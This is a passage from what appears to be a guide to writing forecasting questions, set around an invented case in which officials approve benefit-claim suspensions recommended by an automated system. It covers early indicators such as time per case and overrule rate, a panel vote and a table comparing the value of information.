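> **Indicator 1.** In 2028, will officials spend a median of less than two minutes on a case before approving a suspension? **Indicator 2.** In 2028, will officials overrule less than 2% of the system's recommendations? Both resolve from the NAO's first report on the department's 2028 case records, and the platform annuls either question if the NAO has not published the figure by 31 December 2029. **Planted errors.** Will the net catch rate be at least 10 percentage points lower in 2030 than in 2027? The criteria given earlier apply. **Panel.** Did officials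 approve most suspensions in 2030 without examining the evidence? The nine judges listed below vote by secret ballot in October 2031 for the answer they think more likely, or "cannot tell". Six votes for either Yes or No decide the question; otherwise the platform annuls it. **Event.** By 31 December 2031, will a UK court, the NAO or a committee of Parliament publish a finding that the department wrongly suspended at least 1,000 claims because officials had not examined the evidence? If none has, the answer is No. **Left out.** Do suspensions discourage eligible people from applying? Nobody has yet proposed a way to separate this effect from other reasons for not applying. The platform will reconsider the question in January 2029.

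The platform can check whether each early indicator is worth including by asking how each possible answer would change the forecast of the panel's vote. In this invented example, forecasters give the panel a 20% chance of voting Yes.

| Indicator | Chance of Yes | Panel votes Yes if indicator is Yes | Panel votes Yes if indicator is No | Value of information, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
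| Median time under two minutes | 30% | 40% | 11% | 10% |
| Overrule rate below 2% | 50% | 25% | 15% | 1.6% |

The time spent on each case is about six times as informative as the overrule rate, so if the platform has room for only one early indicator, it should keep time per case.
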